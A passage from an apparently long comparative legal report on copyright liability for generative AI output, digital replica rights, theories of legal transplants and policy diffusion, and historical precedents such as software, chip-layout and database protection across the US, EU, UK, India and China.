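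The court awarded the rightsholder 10,000 yuan of the 300,000 it had claimed. It also ordered the operator to filter its service until ordinary prompts about Ultraman no longer produced recognisable pictures of him. It did not order the operator to remove Ultraman from the training data, because the operator had not trained the model. Limiting the order to ordinary prompts partly answers Guadamuz's objection, because a provider does not have to stop every user who is determined to extract a protected character.

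The second platform let users upload pictures, train add-on models on them and share the results. Some users shared models that reliably drew Ultraman. In September 2024, and again on appeal that December, Hangzhou courts held the platform secondarily liable for contributing to its users' infringement. The users had done the copying, but the platform should have noticed and acted because the character was famous, the infringing models were easy to find and the platform earned money from the service. It had to pay 30,000 yuan. In a later Shanghai case about Medusa, a character from a popular online novel, the user who had trained the add-on model had to pay, but the platform was not liable because it had taken reasonable measures.

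Liability under the Chinese rule therefore depends on what each company did. A service that generates the image can infringe directly, while a platform that hosts users' models is liable only if it was careless. This is in tension with *Li v. Liu*. If Li is the author because he steered the software, it is not obvious why the provider should be liable, rather than the user, when a user steers it towards Ultraman. A court could hold both the user and the provider liable, but no Chinese court seems to have reconciled the two lines of cases.

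### American and Indian courts have said little about output

The United States has by far the most lawsuits, and DLA Piper expects courts elsewhere to study their outcomes closely. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new lawsuits that month. Most of the important rulings concern whether training is fair use, a defence that permits some copying without a licence. In September 2026, a federal appeals court rejected the defence for a company that had copied legal material from Thomson Reuters (Music Business Worldwide, *US appeals court rejects 'fair use' defense over AI training*, 2026), but that case was about building training data.

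The absence of infringing output helped Anthropic and Meta when trial judges accepted their fair use defenses in June 2025. Anthropic had placed filters between its model and the public, and Meta's model would not reproduce more than about fifty words of any plaintiff's book. The Munich judges cited the lack of infringing output to distinguish both rulings from the case against Suno, according to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026).

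Judge Sidney Stein has come closest to deciding a claim about output. In October 2025 he refused to dismiss the authors' claim against OpenAI, because a jury could find ChatGPT's summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* substantially similar to the novel. That ruling only lets the claim proceed. *Music industry intervenes in Open AI's big legal battle* (Cooke, 2026) reports that the wider dispute, in which newspapers are also suing, still centres on fair use. Disney and Universal's lawsuit against Midjourney over pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and Shrek may produce a more direct answer.

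American law makes it harder than German law does to hold the provider liable. For direct liability, judges generally ask whether the defendant caused the copying itself or merely ran a machine that copies on a customer's command. For secondary liability, the Supreme Court held in *Cox v. Sony* in March 2026 that a company must have encouraged its customers' infringement or offered a service tailored to it, and that knowing about the infringement is not enough. *Cox* concerned an internet access provider, which does not create what its customers copy, so plaintiffs will argue that an image generator is different. If judges reject that argument, American users could be liable for output that a German court would attribute to the provider.

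India's leading case is the news agency ANI's suit against OpenAI in the Delhi High Court. In November 2024 the court identified four issues, including whether using ANI's reports to answer users infringes copyright and whether an Indian court has jurisdiction when the servers are abroad. In August 2026 Guadamuz mentioned a recent Delhi decision as another dispute in which jurisdiction and the ability to extract infringing output were central. India still has no settled rule on whether the provider or the user is liable for output.

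### Providers are the main target, and filters are the main defence

| Jurisdiction | Who is liable when output copies a work? | Precautions that have counted | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Provider, in two German rulings; provider under conditions, in Szpunar's opinion | Effective measures against copying, in Szpunar's test | German appeal pending; Court of Justice yet to rule |
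| China | Provider that generates the image; platform only if careless | Filters, complaint channels, warnings, labels | Several rulings, none binding nationwide |
| United States | Undecided | Filters, as part of the fair use defence | Suits pending |
| United Kingdom | Undecided for copyright; provider for trade marks | Blocked prompts, which led Getty to drop its claim | Appeal pending on a different point |
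| India | Undecided | None yet | Suits pending |

If the German rulings count provisionally as the EU's position, two jurisdictions have decided this question, and both can hold the provider directly liable. The agreement index is 1.0, but it rests on a single pair. The user has been the main defendant in few cases, partly because rightsholders tend to sue the provider. A company with millions of customers has money and can change the system, unlike an individual user.

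Filters help defendants in several countries for different legal reasons. They are evidence of care in China, support fair use in the United States and can remove the reason to sue in Britain. A provider can therefore reduce its risk everywhere with much the same technical work, although a filter would not be a complete defence in Munich, where judges treat memorisation itself as an infringement.

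Courts reached these results largely on their own. The Guangzhou ruling came 21 months before the first GEMA judgment, and nothing suggests that the Munich judges relied on it. They discussed American cases at length in the Suno ruling only because they were applying American law to training done in the United States. Guadamuz considers that analysis well made but doubts that an American court would enforce the order for Suno to stop training in the United States. Szpunar's opinion also cites American trial rulings, which Schrepel lists among the sources for its claims about markets. The courts' largely separate work fits what Holzinger and Knill call independent problem-solving, and it leaves room for sharp differences if American judges decide that users do the copying.

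### Digital replicas in American law

Copyright gives little help to people whose voice or face an AI system imitates. The American voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued the company Lovo for selling clones of their voices. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed their claim that the clones infringed copyright in their recordings, because that copyright does not cover a new recording that sounds the same. The judge let them proceed under New York's civil rights law, which forbids commercial use of a person's voice or picture without consent.

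US state law provides most of the protection against AI copies of a person. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects everyone's voice, real or simulated, from use without permission. Companies that supply software whose primary purpose is to make unauthorised imitations can also be liable under the act. California lets the estates of dead performers claim at least $10,000 for unauthorised digital replicas in films and recordings. A separate California statute voids vague contract terms that let a studio replace an actor with a replica. Other states protect only some people or some uses.

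US federal law covers only the most harmful cases. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The broader NO FAKES Act would give everyone a national right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance. Senators reintroduced it in April 2025, but Congress does not appear to have passed it by early December 2026.

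### Europe has many national rights and a Danish proposal

EU law has no general right over one's voice or face. Data protection law gives people some control over recordings and photographs of themselves, and national personality rights cover the rest. In August 2025 a Berlin court ordered a YouTube creator to pay €4,000 for using an AI imitation of a well-known dubbing actor's voice in two videos. The creator had never used a recording of the actor, but viewers would recognise the voice. The court based the sum on what a licence would have cost. Unlike in the GEMA cases, the user of the tool was liable.

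Denmark's government proposed a more general solution in 2025. Its amendment to the Copyright Act would let anyone, famous or not, object to the sharing of realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice without consent. The protection would last until fifty years after death, and parody and satire would remain lawful. Performers would also get a right against imitations of their performances. The government wanted the amendment to take effect on 31 March 2026 and said it would promote the idea to other EU member states.

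Placing the right in copyright law lets platforms use their existing procedures for removing material that infringes copyright. But copyright is designed for things people sell, and a person who signs away control of their own face may regret it. Denmark is one of 27 EU member states, so its law cannot by itself change the EU's position. Italy's 2025 AI law instead made it a crime to harm people by spreading deceptive AI imitations of them, with one to five years in prison.

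### India relies on orders and China on its Civil Code

India has no statute on digital replicas, so celebrities ask the courts for protection. In September 2023 the Delhi High Court barred sixteen defendants and anyone else from exploiting the actor Anil Kapoor's name, image, voice and catchphrase, including through AI. In July 2024 the Bombay High Court protected the singer Arijit Singh and found that offering a tool that converts any voice into a celebrity's without permission violates the celebrity's rights. Many actors and singers have obtained similar orders since.

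These orders are fast and broad, and often bind unknown defendants as well as named ones. India's amended IT Rules now give platforms three hours to act on a court order, down from 36. But most of the orders are interim and judges made them after hearing only one side, so they contain little discussion of parody or free speech. They also depend on the claimant's fame, and it is unclear whether an unknown voice actor would get the same help.

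In China, a little-known voice actor won compensation for an AI copy of her voice. The Civil Code, in force since 2021, forbids people to violate someone's portrait right by forging their image with technology, and gives voices comparable protection. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court applied this to the case of Ms Yin, whose recordings a media company had passed to a software developer, which used them to build a text-to-speech product. The media company owned the copyright in the recordings, but the court held that this did not include permission to make an AI version of her voice. Because listeners could recognise her in the product, the court ordered the two companies to pay her 250,000 yuan.

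Lehrman and Sage made much the same complaint in New York, where they had recorded their voices for what they believed were limited purposes. The two courts applied different statutes, but both treated the right in a recording as separate from the right in a voice, which is probably the most transferable idea in these cases.

### Britain has not begun its consultation

British law has no general right in one's image or voice. A celebrity can sue for passing off, a claim against traders who mislead customers, but must show that buyers would believe she had endorsed the product. Rihanna won on this basis against Topshop in 2015 over a T-shirt with her photograph. A viewer who knows that a voice is AI-generated may not be misled, so the claim could fail where one in China or Tennessee would succeed.

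The government planned a consultation on digital replicas for summer 2026. In October Dame Caroline Dinenage was still asking ministers when it would start. Even if the consultation opened early in 2027, a statute would be unlikely before 2028.

### Similar wrongs, different rights

| Jurisdiction | National or EU-wide right to stop commercial use of a digital replica? | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
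| China | Yes | Civil Code |
| India | Yes, provisionally and mainly for celebrities | High Court orders |
| United States | No | State laws; federal law on intimate images |
| European Union | No | National personality rights; data protection |
| United Kingdom | No | Passing off and other general claims |

Two jurisdictions are on one side and three on the other, so 4 of the 10 pairs agree and the index is 0.4. Convergence would need two of the three without a general right to adopt one. The American bill and the Danish proposal show what such laws might contain, but neither the US nor the EU seems close to enacting one.

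The five jurisdictions differ less in simple cases than the index suggests. An advertiser who cloned a famous actor's voice to fake an endorsement would risk losing in all of them, although in the United States the risk would depend on the state. The differences appear when the person is unknown or dead, when nobody is misled, or when the claim is against the toolmaker. Indian judges borrowed part of their doctrine from the American right of publicity long before generative AI. The recent voice rulings in Berlin, Beijing and New York, however, each rest on domestic law, and they are alike more because the facts were similar than because judges followed one another.

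## How do legal rules spread, and do they work the same way abroad?

The judges in Berlin, Beijing and New York who protected people's voices reached similar results independently. Lawmakers, however, often copy rules from other countries. India's clause on computer-generated works, for example, came six years after a very similar British one. How far the five jurisdictions converge depends partly on how easily such rules spread and whether they have the same effect in each country.

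### Watson, Legrand and the tomato plant

A legal transplant is a rule that one country takes from another's law. The Scottish legal historian Alan Watson (1974), in *Legal Transplants*, denied that a society's laws usually grow out of its own conditions. In *Comparative Law and Legal Change*, Watson found it startling how easily legal rules move from one society to another and how long they last.

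Watson's best evidence was Roman law. In the sixth century the emperor Justinian's lawyers modelled their student textbook, the *Institutes*, on one that Gaius had written four centuries earlier. Justinian's version later shaped local laws across western Europe and then the modern civil codes. Watson also traced the plan of Blackstone's *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765–69) to a scholar's flawed attempt to outline the structure of Justinian's book. These societies had little in common with ancient Rome, yet their lawyers used its rules. Watson's explanation was that thinking about law is hard and slow, and copying spares lawmakers the effort.

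Pierre Legrand, a comparative lawyer at the Sorbonne, denied that legal transplants happen at all. In *The Impossibility of ‘Legal Transplants’* (1997), he argued that the metaphor misrepresents how law crosses borders, because a rule includes the way lawyers read it as well as its words. Lawyers read a statute through assumptions they learned in training, about what counts as proof or how far a judge may stretch a text. A country that copies the wording doesn't copy those assumptions, so it ends up with a new rule in the old wording. In *European Legal Systems Are Not Converging* (1996), he had already rejected the idea that Europe's legal systems were growing alike.

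Watson replied by comparing a borrowed rule to a tomato seedling that a gardener sells and the buyer grows in different soil with different feed. The plant may flourish or wither, but Watson thought it absurd to conclude that nobody had moved it. He also accepted that a transplanted rule is not the same as it was in its previous home. The two men therefore disagreed less than the titles of their works suggest, since both expected the same text to produce different results in different places. Evidence is needed to show how much changes and under what conditions.

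Legal transplants became a central subject of comparative law after Watson's 1974 book, and Legrand's essays later drew even more attention to them, according to Graziadei's history of the debate. Comparative lawyers have long been suspicious of standard solutions. Michaels (2013), in *One Size Can Fit All*, questioned that suspicion by comparing legal transplants with the way IKEA sells furniture around the world. The comparison suits rules that need little local knowledge, such as one listing the fields a video's metadata must contain, better than rules that need a great deal, such as one requiring the author's own creative choices.

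The clause on computer-generated works supports both Watson and Legrand. The resemblance between the Indian and British versions makes it likely, but doesn't prove, that India took the clause from Britain. If it did, the clause spread as easily as Watson would expect. But the two countries test originality differently, so nearly the same clause could protect Thaler's picture in India but not in Britain, as Legrand would expect.

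### When borrowed law works

Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, measured how well borrowed legal systems work. Their sample of 49 countries excluded socialist countries, including China. They classed ten countries, including the United States, Britain, France and Germany, as having developed their own legal systems. The other 39 had received theirs from abroad, mostly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Of these, 11 had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or were already familiar with its basic principles, and 28 met neither condition.

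The study combined five ratings of each legal system from 1980 to 1995, covering the efficiency of the courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks that the government would seize property or break contracts. After adjusting for each country's family of law (English, French, German or Scandinavian) and its membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the 28 unprepared countries scored lower by 70% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely countries differ. The 11 prepared countries did about as well as those that had developed their own law. French-style law lowered the score by 48% of a standard deviation, so the way a country received its law mattered more than whose law it was. With a second set of ratings, from 1997 and 1998, the gap for the 28 unprepared countries grew to 87% of a standard deviation.

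Some examples from Berkowitz and colleagues count against the common assumption that rules adopted by choice work better than rules adopted under pressure, though they did not test it. Colombia chose Spain's commercial code of 1829 freely but copied it almost blindly. It left out a requirement, still common in Europe, that the state approve each new corporation, then introduced one later in the century, when most other countries had relaxed theirs. The legislative records contain no reasons for either change. Japan, by contrast, compared French and German models for years, settled mainly on the German one and left room for local custom. Australia and Canada received English law as colonies, but it worked there because the settlers who dominated them already knew it.

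The result is less secure for a single rule than for a whole legal system. The researchers used their own judgment to decide which countries were prepared, although the findings held when they reclassified the doubtful ones. Only four of the 28 unprepared countries belonged to the OECD, against 18 of the other 21, so the effect of a poor reception is hard to separate from the other things that keep courts weak and countries poor. Their account of how law fails is still useful for AI output. Judges and lawyers who do not understand a rule's purpose avoid it or apply it oddly, people stop relying on it, and nobody pushes to improve it.

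Israel offers a closer comparison because it borrowed a copyright rule. It had inherited the British rule of fair dealing, which permits copying only for listed purposes such as criticism. The Copyright Act of 2007 replaced this with a test modelled on American fair use, which has an open list of purposes and four factors for judges to weigh. The American government and copyright companies have opposed the spread of fair use, partly because judges abroad lack the American precedents that make its results predictable. Niva Elkin-Koren and Neil Netanel's *Transplanting Fair Use across the Globe* (2021) challenges this commercial version of Legrand's argument, using Israel as its case study.

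Israel was well prepared by the standard of Berkowitz and colleagues. Its Supreme Court had used the American fair use factors as early as 1993, in a case about a cartoonist who had borrowed Donald Duck, so judges knew them before parliament enacted them. They still did not always apply them as Americans would. In 2009 a Tel Aviv judge accepted that streaming Premier League football without permission was fair use, partly because watching sport has social value. An American judge would probably never have accepted that argument, and Israel's Supreme Court disagreed with the ruling in 2012. One trial ruling is thin evidence, but it suggests that even a familiar and freely chosen rule can take years to settle.

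### Why one government follows another

Policy diffusion occurs when one government's choice changes the chance that another makes the same choice. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett, 2007) sorts the explanations into four groups: learning, competition, coercion and social construction. Each predicts a different pattern of diffusion. In social construction, which other writers call imitation or emulation, experts and international organisations define what a modern state ought to do, and governments conform in order to look like one.

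| Mechanism | Why the second government follows | Sign by which to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | It has evidence that the rule worked elsewhere | Adoption comes after results are known, and officials cite them |
| Competition | It fears losing business, or hopes to attract it | Governments react to rivals in the same market, and more strongly where trade is at stake |
| Coercion | A stronger government or institution threatens a penalty or offers a reward | Adoption follows a threat, a deadline or a condition attached to aid or trade |
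| Imitation | It wants to resemble a government it admires | Quick copying of a leader, with little discussion of effects |

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, separated the four mechanisms. They recorded when each of the 675 largest American cities adopted any of three kinds of smoking rule between 1975 and 2000: limits in government buildings, limits in restaurants, and restrictions on sales to young people. For each rule, they estimated the odds that a city without it would adopt it in a given year, adjusting for the city's population, income, education and form of government, and for how many people in the state smoked.

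They first tested each mechanism by itself:

- For learning, they used the share of the state's population that already lived under the same rule in other cities. An increase of ten percentage points raised the odds of adoption by 49%.
- For competition, they counted people in cities within ten miles that had no such rule, because smokers might take their custom there. A city with three equally large neighbours of this kind had 14% lower odds of adopting the rule than a city with no neighbours.
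- For imitation, they looked at the nearest bigger city. Where it already had the rule, the smaller city was three times as likely to adopt it.
- For coercion, they looked at state law. A state smoking law cut the odds of a local one by 26%, and a law that barred cities from making their own rules cut them by 94%.

When Shipan and Volden put all four mechanisms into one calculation, the estimated effect of imitation shrank the most. A bigger neighbour's rule now raised the odds of adoption by a little under 60% instead of tripling them, because much of what had looked like imitation was learning from cities across the state. Imitation also faded fastest. Its estimated effect fell by nearly half when they predicted adoption from conditions two years earlier, while the effects of learning and competition each fell by less than a quarter. Larger cities learned more, worried less about their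 neighbours and imitated less.

Shipan and Volden infer motives from patterns, and their measure of learning captures only the opportunity to learn. They defend that measure by arguing that smoking rules were clear successes that cities rarely repealed. Nobody can yet say the same of AI labels. The EU's duty to label deep fakes is four months old and China's measures are fifteen months old, so a government that copied either now would have little evidence of results.

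Governments may learn poorly even when evidence exists. Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons concluded from a set of international studies that fully rational learning requires more information and inference than governments can manage. They found strong support for competition and imitation as reasons policies spread. Competition was clearest where investors could connect a policy directly with their returns, as with taxes and investor protection. A rule on AI labels affects returns less plainly than a tax rate does, so competition for AI companies explains labelling rules less well than it explains tax policy. Investors are more likely to notice a rule that makes providers liable for their output.

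Later work on smoking rules has extended the idea to the debates that precede a law. *Policy Diffusion*, a study of how people in American states described smoking restrictions, found that the adoption of restrictions by other states in a state's network partly predicted the terms of its own debate. Vocabulary may therefore be an early sign of borrowing. British ministers use "digital replicas", the term in the US Copyright Office's report, though Britain has not yet consulted on the subject. But a British bill could use the same term and still create very different rights from the American one.

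### Environmental rules in 24 countries

Results from cities in one country may not hold between countries with no common government. *Environmental Policy Convergence* (Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer, 2008) covers 24 industrialised countries: most of the EU's older members, Norway, Switzerland, five central and eastern European states, the United States, Mexico and Japan. It uses the same 40 policies as Holzinger's earlier work on measuring convergence, including lead in petrol, car emissions and waste recycling. National experts completed questionnaires on the rules in force in 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000, and the researchers compared all 276 pairs of countries.

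Average policy similarity between countries rose from 0.04 in 1970 to 0.56 in 2000, on a scale from 0 to 1. In 2000 it was 0.65 for having a policy at all but only 0.33 for the exact limits. Policies with a binding international standard scored 0.67, and the others 0.45.

The researchers then tested three explanations. Harmonisation means that EU or treaty law requires countries to adopt a rule. Communication means that officials who meet regularly in international bodies pick up one another's ideas. Regulatory competition means that countries adjust their rules because their firms compete. The evidence supported the first two. Pairs of countries that joined more of the same institutions converged more, especially when the institutions could impose obligations. Pairs that had belonged together to bodies with a lot of discussion also converged more. The volume of trade between two countries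 had no detectable effect on convergence.

International communication helped policies spread but did not bring their limits closer together, and may even have pushed them slightly apart. Officials seem to come home from international meetings with the idea for a rule and then fill in the details themselves. Hungary, however, copied Germany's strict limits on industrial discharges into water, though it had no duty to do so.

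The finding on competition has since become less certain. Holzinger and Sommerer (2011) extended the data to 2005 and found that standards had risen, contrary to the usual fear that countries undercut one another. They also found that governments sought international harmonisation when competition was imminent. If that is right, trade can push countries towards a common rule by making them negotiate one. A test that treats competition and harmonisation as rival explanations would miss this effect.

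Environmental policy differs from copyright policy for AI output in two important ways. Pollution physically crosses borders, which gives governments a reason to bind one another. More than half of the 24 countries also belonged by 2000 to the EU, which imposed emission limits on its members. No institution can impose copyright rules for AI output on all five jurisdictions, so the strongest cause of convergence in these data is mostly absent, though a treaty or trade agreement could change that.

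### Similar rules without copying

Governments can adopt similar rules without influencing one another, just as people on a street open their umbrellas at about the same time when it starts to rain. *Transnational diffusion*, a review of the field, reports a consensus that diffusion results from interdependence, meaning that one government's choice affects another's. Two countries that make similar choices only because they face the same problem show convergence but not diffusion.

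Similar rules on generative AI are easy to mistake for evidence that countries are copying each other. The same few products reached users in most of the world within months, so governments faced the same problems at almost the same time. A single litigant can also create the appearance of a trend, as Thaler did by bringing the claims that led both the United States and India to refuse to treat his system as an author.

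Both large studies tried to remove such common causes by allowing for domestic conditions. The environmental study shows how hard that is. A model using only domestic conditions, such as income and energy use, accounted for 53% of the variation in convergence, one using only harmonisation and communication accounted for 58%, and one using all these factors accounted for just 59%. Part of this overlap arises because each model also allowed for the decade. But countries that belong to the same organisations also tend to be rich, close together and worried about the same things, and no statistical model can fully separate those influences.

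Five jurisdictions make only ten pairs, too few for statistics to be much use, so the evidence has to come from the rules and the records of how they were made. Shared arbitrary details are better evidence of borrowing than shared sensible ones. Any government that wants labels will require them to be visible, but two governments are unlikely to choose the same odd percentage independently. Shared drafting errors are stronger evidence still, because two governments would not reach the same error by reasoning separately about the problem.

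India's labelling rules show the limits of such clues. India published its draft the month after China's measures took effect, and both set a minimum size for visible labels and required large platforms to check what users declared. These similarities suggest borrowing, but India chose a different minimum size and then dropped it. Both countries also have huge social media platforms and widespread deepfakes, which could explain the other similarities. Without an Indian drafting document that discusses the Chinese standard, it is fairer to describe India's rules as an independent response to similar problems.

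Influence can also leave two countries further apart. Watson noticed that lawmakers who reject a foreign rule may still frame their own law around it, as the drafters of the French civil code did with Roman rules on wrongful injury. A borrowed precedent can divide countries too, as when the Indian Registrar relied on the American photograph case to make Thaler the author. Competition can also divide them. If Britain chose not to require labelling because the EU did, hoping to attract AI companies, the EU's rule would have influenced Britain, but the agreement index would not rise.

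### Predictions for AI output

Broad duties will probably spread before their details do, as happened with environmental rules. If rules on AI output follow that pattern, more of the five will require a label by 2031 than will agree on its size, its wording or who must add it. A government copying the EU's icon or China's minimum lettering size exactly would be evidence against this prediction.

Technical rules should keep their effect abroad better than rules about creativity. Detectors in Delhi and Brussels can read a metadata field the same way, but a court that must find an author's creative choices in a list of prompts will rely on its own earlier cases. If Britain and India both adopted the Beijing Internet Court's approach to prompts word for word, their judges could still disagree about the lighthouse picture, because neither country has the body of Chinese cases on what records a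 claimant must keep. Comparing judgments on similar facts a few years after adoption would test this.

Rules that a country adopts under pressure are likely to work less like the original than rules it chooses, but mainly when the pressure leaves no time to adapt them. Colombia's experience suggests that a rule a government copies freely but without studying it would do just as badly. The signs that a copied rule is working badly would be few cases, little official guidance and repeated amendment soon after adoption. Hardly anyone uses the British clause on computer-generated works even in Britain, so a low number of cases abroad would not prove that it works worse there.

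Governments that copy the EU's labelling rules out of admiration will probably do so soon. Among American cities, the tendency to imitate a bigger neighbour faded within about two years, although national parliaments move more slowly than city councils and the comparison is loose. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, and Britain has not followed. If Britain adopts a labelling duty in 2029 or later, the reason is more likely to be evidence that labels work, or pressure from firms that already use them, than imitation.

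The American states are the closest match to the cities Shipan and Volden studied, because Congress can bar them from passing rules just as states barred cities. A federal law that overrode state rules on AI labels would probably stop nearly all new ones, though states might rush to pass rules first if the law took effect after a delay. Shipan and Volden report that North Carolina gave its localities three months to pass smoking rules before a state ban on new ones began. The localities passed 89 in that time, compared with 16 in all the years before.

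## What happened when earlier technologies raised similar questions?

Smoking rules and pollution limits show how governments influence one another, but they don't concern ownership. Lawmakers have also had to decide who owns computer programs, the layouts of computer chips, databases, works that computers generate, and inventions that Thaler credits to his AI system. For each of these five cases, as for AI output, we can ask whether at least four of the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom, India and China ended up with the same basic rule, and how many years that took after the first government acted.

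### Software

In the 1970s it was unclear whether copyright covered computer programs, because people write them but their final form is a string of numbers that only a machine reads. WIPO favoured a separate right and published model provisions for one in 1978. An American commission recommended copyright in the same year, and Congress followed its advice in December 1980 by adding a definition of "computer program" to the Copyright Act.

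Japan nearly took WIPO's route. Its trade ministry drafted a bill for a program right that would have lasted about fifteen years and allowed compulsory licences, under which an owner must let others use a program for a fee. The American government and American software companies objected because their programs would have had much weaker protection in Japan than at home. Japan dropped the plan and put programs into its Copyright Act in 1985. The decision also had domestic causes. Japan's culture agency, which administered copyright, had opposed the bill, and a Tokyo court had already protected a video game's program under copyright in 1982. Courts in several other industrial countries had also independently decided that copyright protected programs before their legislatures acted.

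India amended its Copyright Act to cover computer programs in 1984, and Britain, France and West Germany acted in 1985, but the protection varied. France protected programs for only 25 years, and in 1985 West Germany's highest civil court set a standard of creativity that most ordinary programs failed to meet. An EU directive of 1991 removed these differences by requiring every member state to protect programs as literary works under one standard of originality. China issued software regulations in the same year. In January 1992, under threat of American trade sanctions, it agreed to give programs the protection that the Berne Convention gives to literary works. TRIPS, the intellectual property agreement that came with the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995, required all WTO members to do the same.

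All five jurisdictions therefore share the basic rule, and four of them had it by 1991, eleven years after the American Act. The details still differ. The EU directive expressly lets people decompile a program (translate it back into readable code) when they need to make another program work with it. American judges have allowed much the same thing since 1992, but as fair use, decided case by case. American pressure moved Japan towards the common rule in 1985, but later kept it from adopting an express exception like the one Europe already had. When a Japanese advisory council proposed one in the 1990s, the US Commerce Department called it contrary to international norms, and the council dropped the proposal.

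### Chip layouts

A chip's layout is the layered pattern of its circuits. Designing a layout took a lot of money and time, but a rival could photograph the layers of a finished chip and copy them cheaply. Copyright fit poorly because a layout is a working part, not an expression. Congress therefore created a new right in the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984, which gives the owner of a registered layout ten years of protection.

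Creating a separate right for chip layouts also meant that the United States did not have to protect foreign layouts like American ones, as the copyright treaties would have required. According to the US Copyright Office's *Protection of Semiconductor Chip Products*, a foreign owner qualifies if the owner's country has a treaty with the United States on layouts, if the chip first goes on sale in the United States, or if the President finds that the owner's country protects American layouts on similar terms. Protecting foreigners only if their state does the same is called reciprocity. The senator who opened the US Senate hearing *Issues Confronting the Semiconductor Industry* (1987) said he and his colleagues had drafted the law "so that it would become the worldwide standard".

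The Act also let the Commerce Department issue interim orders protecting chip-design owners whose countries were making good-faith efforts and reasonable progress towards a law of their own. *Public Law 100-159* (1987) extended this arrangement. A foreign chip maker thus had protection in the American market while its parliament was still debating, but would lose it if the legislation stalled.

Countries that sold chips responded quickly. Japan passed a law in 1985, the European Community adopted a directive in 1986, and Britain issued regulations in 1987. A notice by the US Patent and Trademark Office (1994) extended interim orders for Japan, Sweden, Australia, the European Community's member states, Canada, Switzerland, Finland and Austria. But the orders were still interim ten years after the Act, and the list did not include India or China.

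WIPO had tried to settle the matter in 1989 with a treaty on chip layouts. The United States and Japan, the two largest producers, rejected it because it allowed compulsory licences and required only eight years of protection. The treaty never came into force, but TRIPS later adopted most of its text, raised the term to ten years and tightened the conditions for licences. India then passed a layout law in 2000, and China issued regulations in 2001, the year it joined the WTO. Four of the five shared the rule after sixteen years, and all five did after seventeen. The rich producers had adopted it because of reciprocity, but the poorer countries did so only when a trade treaty required it.

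Chip makers have hardly used the right they asked for. Goldberg (1993), in *Global Dimensions of Intellectual Property Rights in Science and Technology*, criticised the American chip protection Act for its definition of the technology, its broad exceptions, and the difficulty of extending protection abroad. American courts have decided only a handful of cases under it, partly because chips soon became too complex to copy by photographing them. Chip protection counts as an example of convergence, but the rule had lost most of its practical importance by the time India and China adopted it.

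### The database right

The EU's database right is the nearest existing model for a related right in AI output. Before 1996, British law protected a database if making it had taken labour and money, while most continental countries required creativity. Britain also produced far more databases than its neighbours, which looked like evidence that protection encouraged production. The Database Directive of 1996 gave copyright to databases whose selection or arrangement is creative, and added a new right for databases that took substantial investment to make, even if they are not creative. The new right lets the maker stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of the contents. It lasts fifteen years from when the database is made, and a substantial new investment restarts the term.

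Only database makers based in the EU qualify for the right unless the EU agrees otherwise, so other countries had the same incentive to legislate as they had with chips. That incentive had little effect outside Europe. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway adopted the right, but their treaty with the EU obliged them to. Russia and South Korea have similar rights, though South Korea's lasts only five years. A WIPO conference in December 1996 did not adopt a draft database treaty. Members of the US Congress introduced several database bills between 1996 and 2004, but none became law.

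The United States refused to create a database right, although American publishers had a reason to want one, since they could not claim copyright for effort alone after *Feist*. The country already led the world in databases without such a right, and the EU had legislated in order to catch up. Scientists and librarians opposed the American bills because they feared having to pay for facts. According to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (2018), a basic argument in the United States was that the right protects data as such, whereas copyright covers only how somebody has selected and arranged it. Reciprocity gives foreign companies a reason to lobby their own government, but it does not help them win when other groups at home stand to lose.

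Evidence that the database right worked might have changed minds, but the European Commission never found any. In its first evaluation, in 2005, it concluded that the right had no proven effect on database production. The number of European entries in a commercial directory of databases fell between 2001 and 2004, just after most member states had put the directive into national law. It rose sharply until 2008, as publishers moved their databases online, and fell again after 2011. These figures are weak evidence in either direction, since registration is voluntary and the directory covers mainly commercial publishers. The Commission asked companies and researchers for better evidence in 2017 but received none. In its second evaluation, it again concluded that the right had no proven effect.

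The EU's Court of Justice had meanwhile narrowed the right. In 2004 it held that only money spent on collecting, checking or presenting existing data counts, not money spent on creating data. The right therefore does not cover the lists of fixtures and runners that football leagues and horse-racing authorities produce when organising their sports, or much of the data that machines generate. A lawmaker who wanted to protect AI output with a similar right would have to decide whether generating a picture counts as creating or collecting.

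Despite this, the Commission did not propose repealing the directive, which had replaced differing national laws with nearly uniform ones. It valued that uniformity even without any effect on investment. Britain kept the right after leaving the EU, but since 2021 British makers have not received the EU right in new databases, nor EU makers the British one. After thirty years, the EU and Britain have a database right and the United States, India and China do not, which gives an agreement index of 0.4.

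### The spread of the British clause on computer-generated works

Published lists of the countries that copied section 9(3) disagree. *Copyright in Generative Deep Learning* (2021) gives Ireland, New Zealand, Hong Kong, South Africa and India. The UK Government leaves out Ireland and South Africa and adds Singapore. AJ Park's *Copyright in works created by AI*, from a New Zealand law firm, mentions Ireland, India and Hong Kong as well as New Zealand. The statutes themselves show seven copies:

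- South Africa added the clause in 1992 and extended it to computer programs, as the text from the South African Government shows.
- India adopted its reworded version in 1994.
- The New Zealand Parliament's *Copyright Act 1994* repeats the British wording almost exactly.
- The Parliament of Namibia included it in its copyright statute of 1994.
- Hong Kong enacted it in 1997. The margins of the Hong Kong Government's *Copyright Ordinance* refer to matching sections of the British Act, which leaves no doubt about the source.
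- Ireland followed in 2000 and covered every kind of computer-generated work, according to the text in the Irish Statute Book.
- The Parliament of Kenya (2001) was the last.

Singapore is probably on the British list by mistake. Its Act does not appear to contain such a clause, and its Court of Appeal held in 2011 that literary works need a human author.

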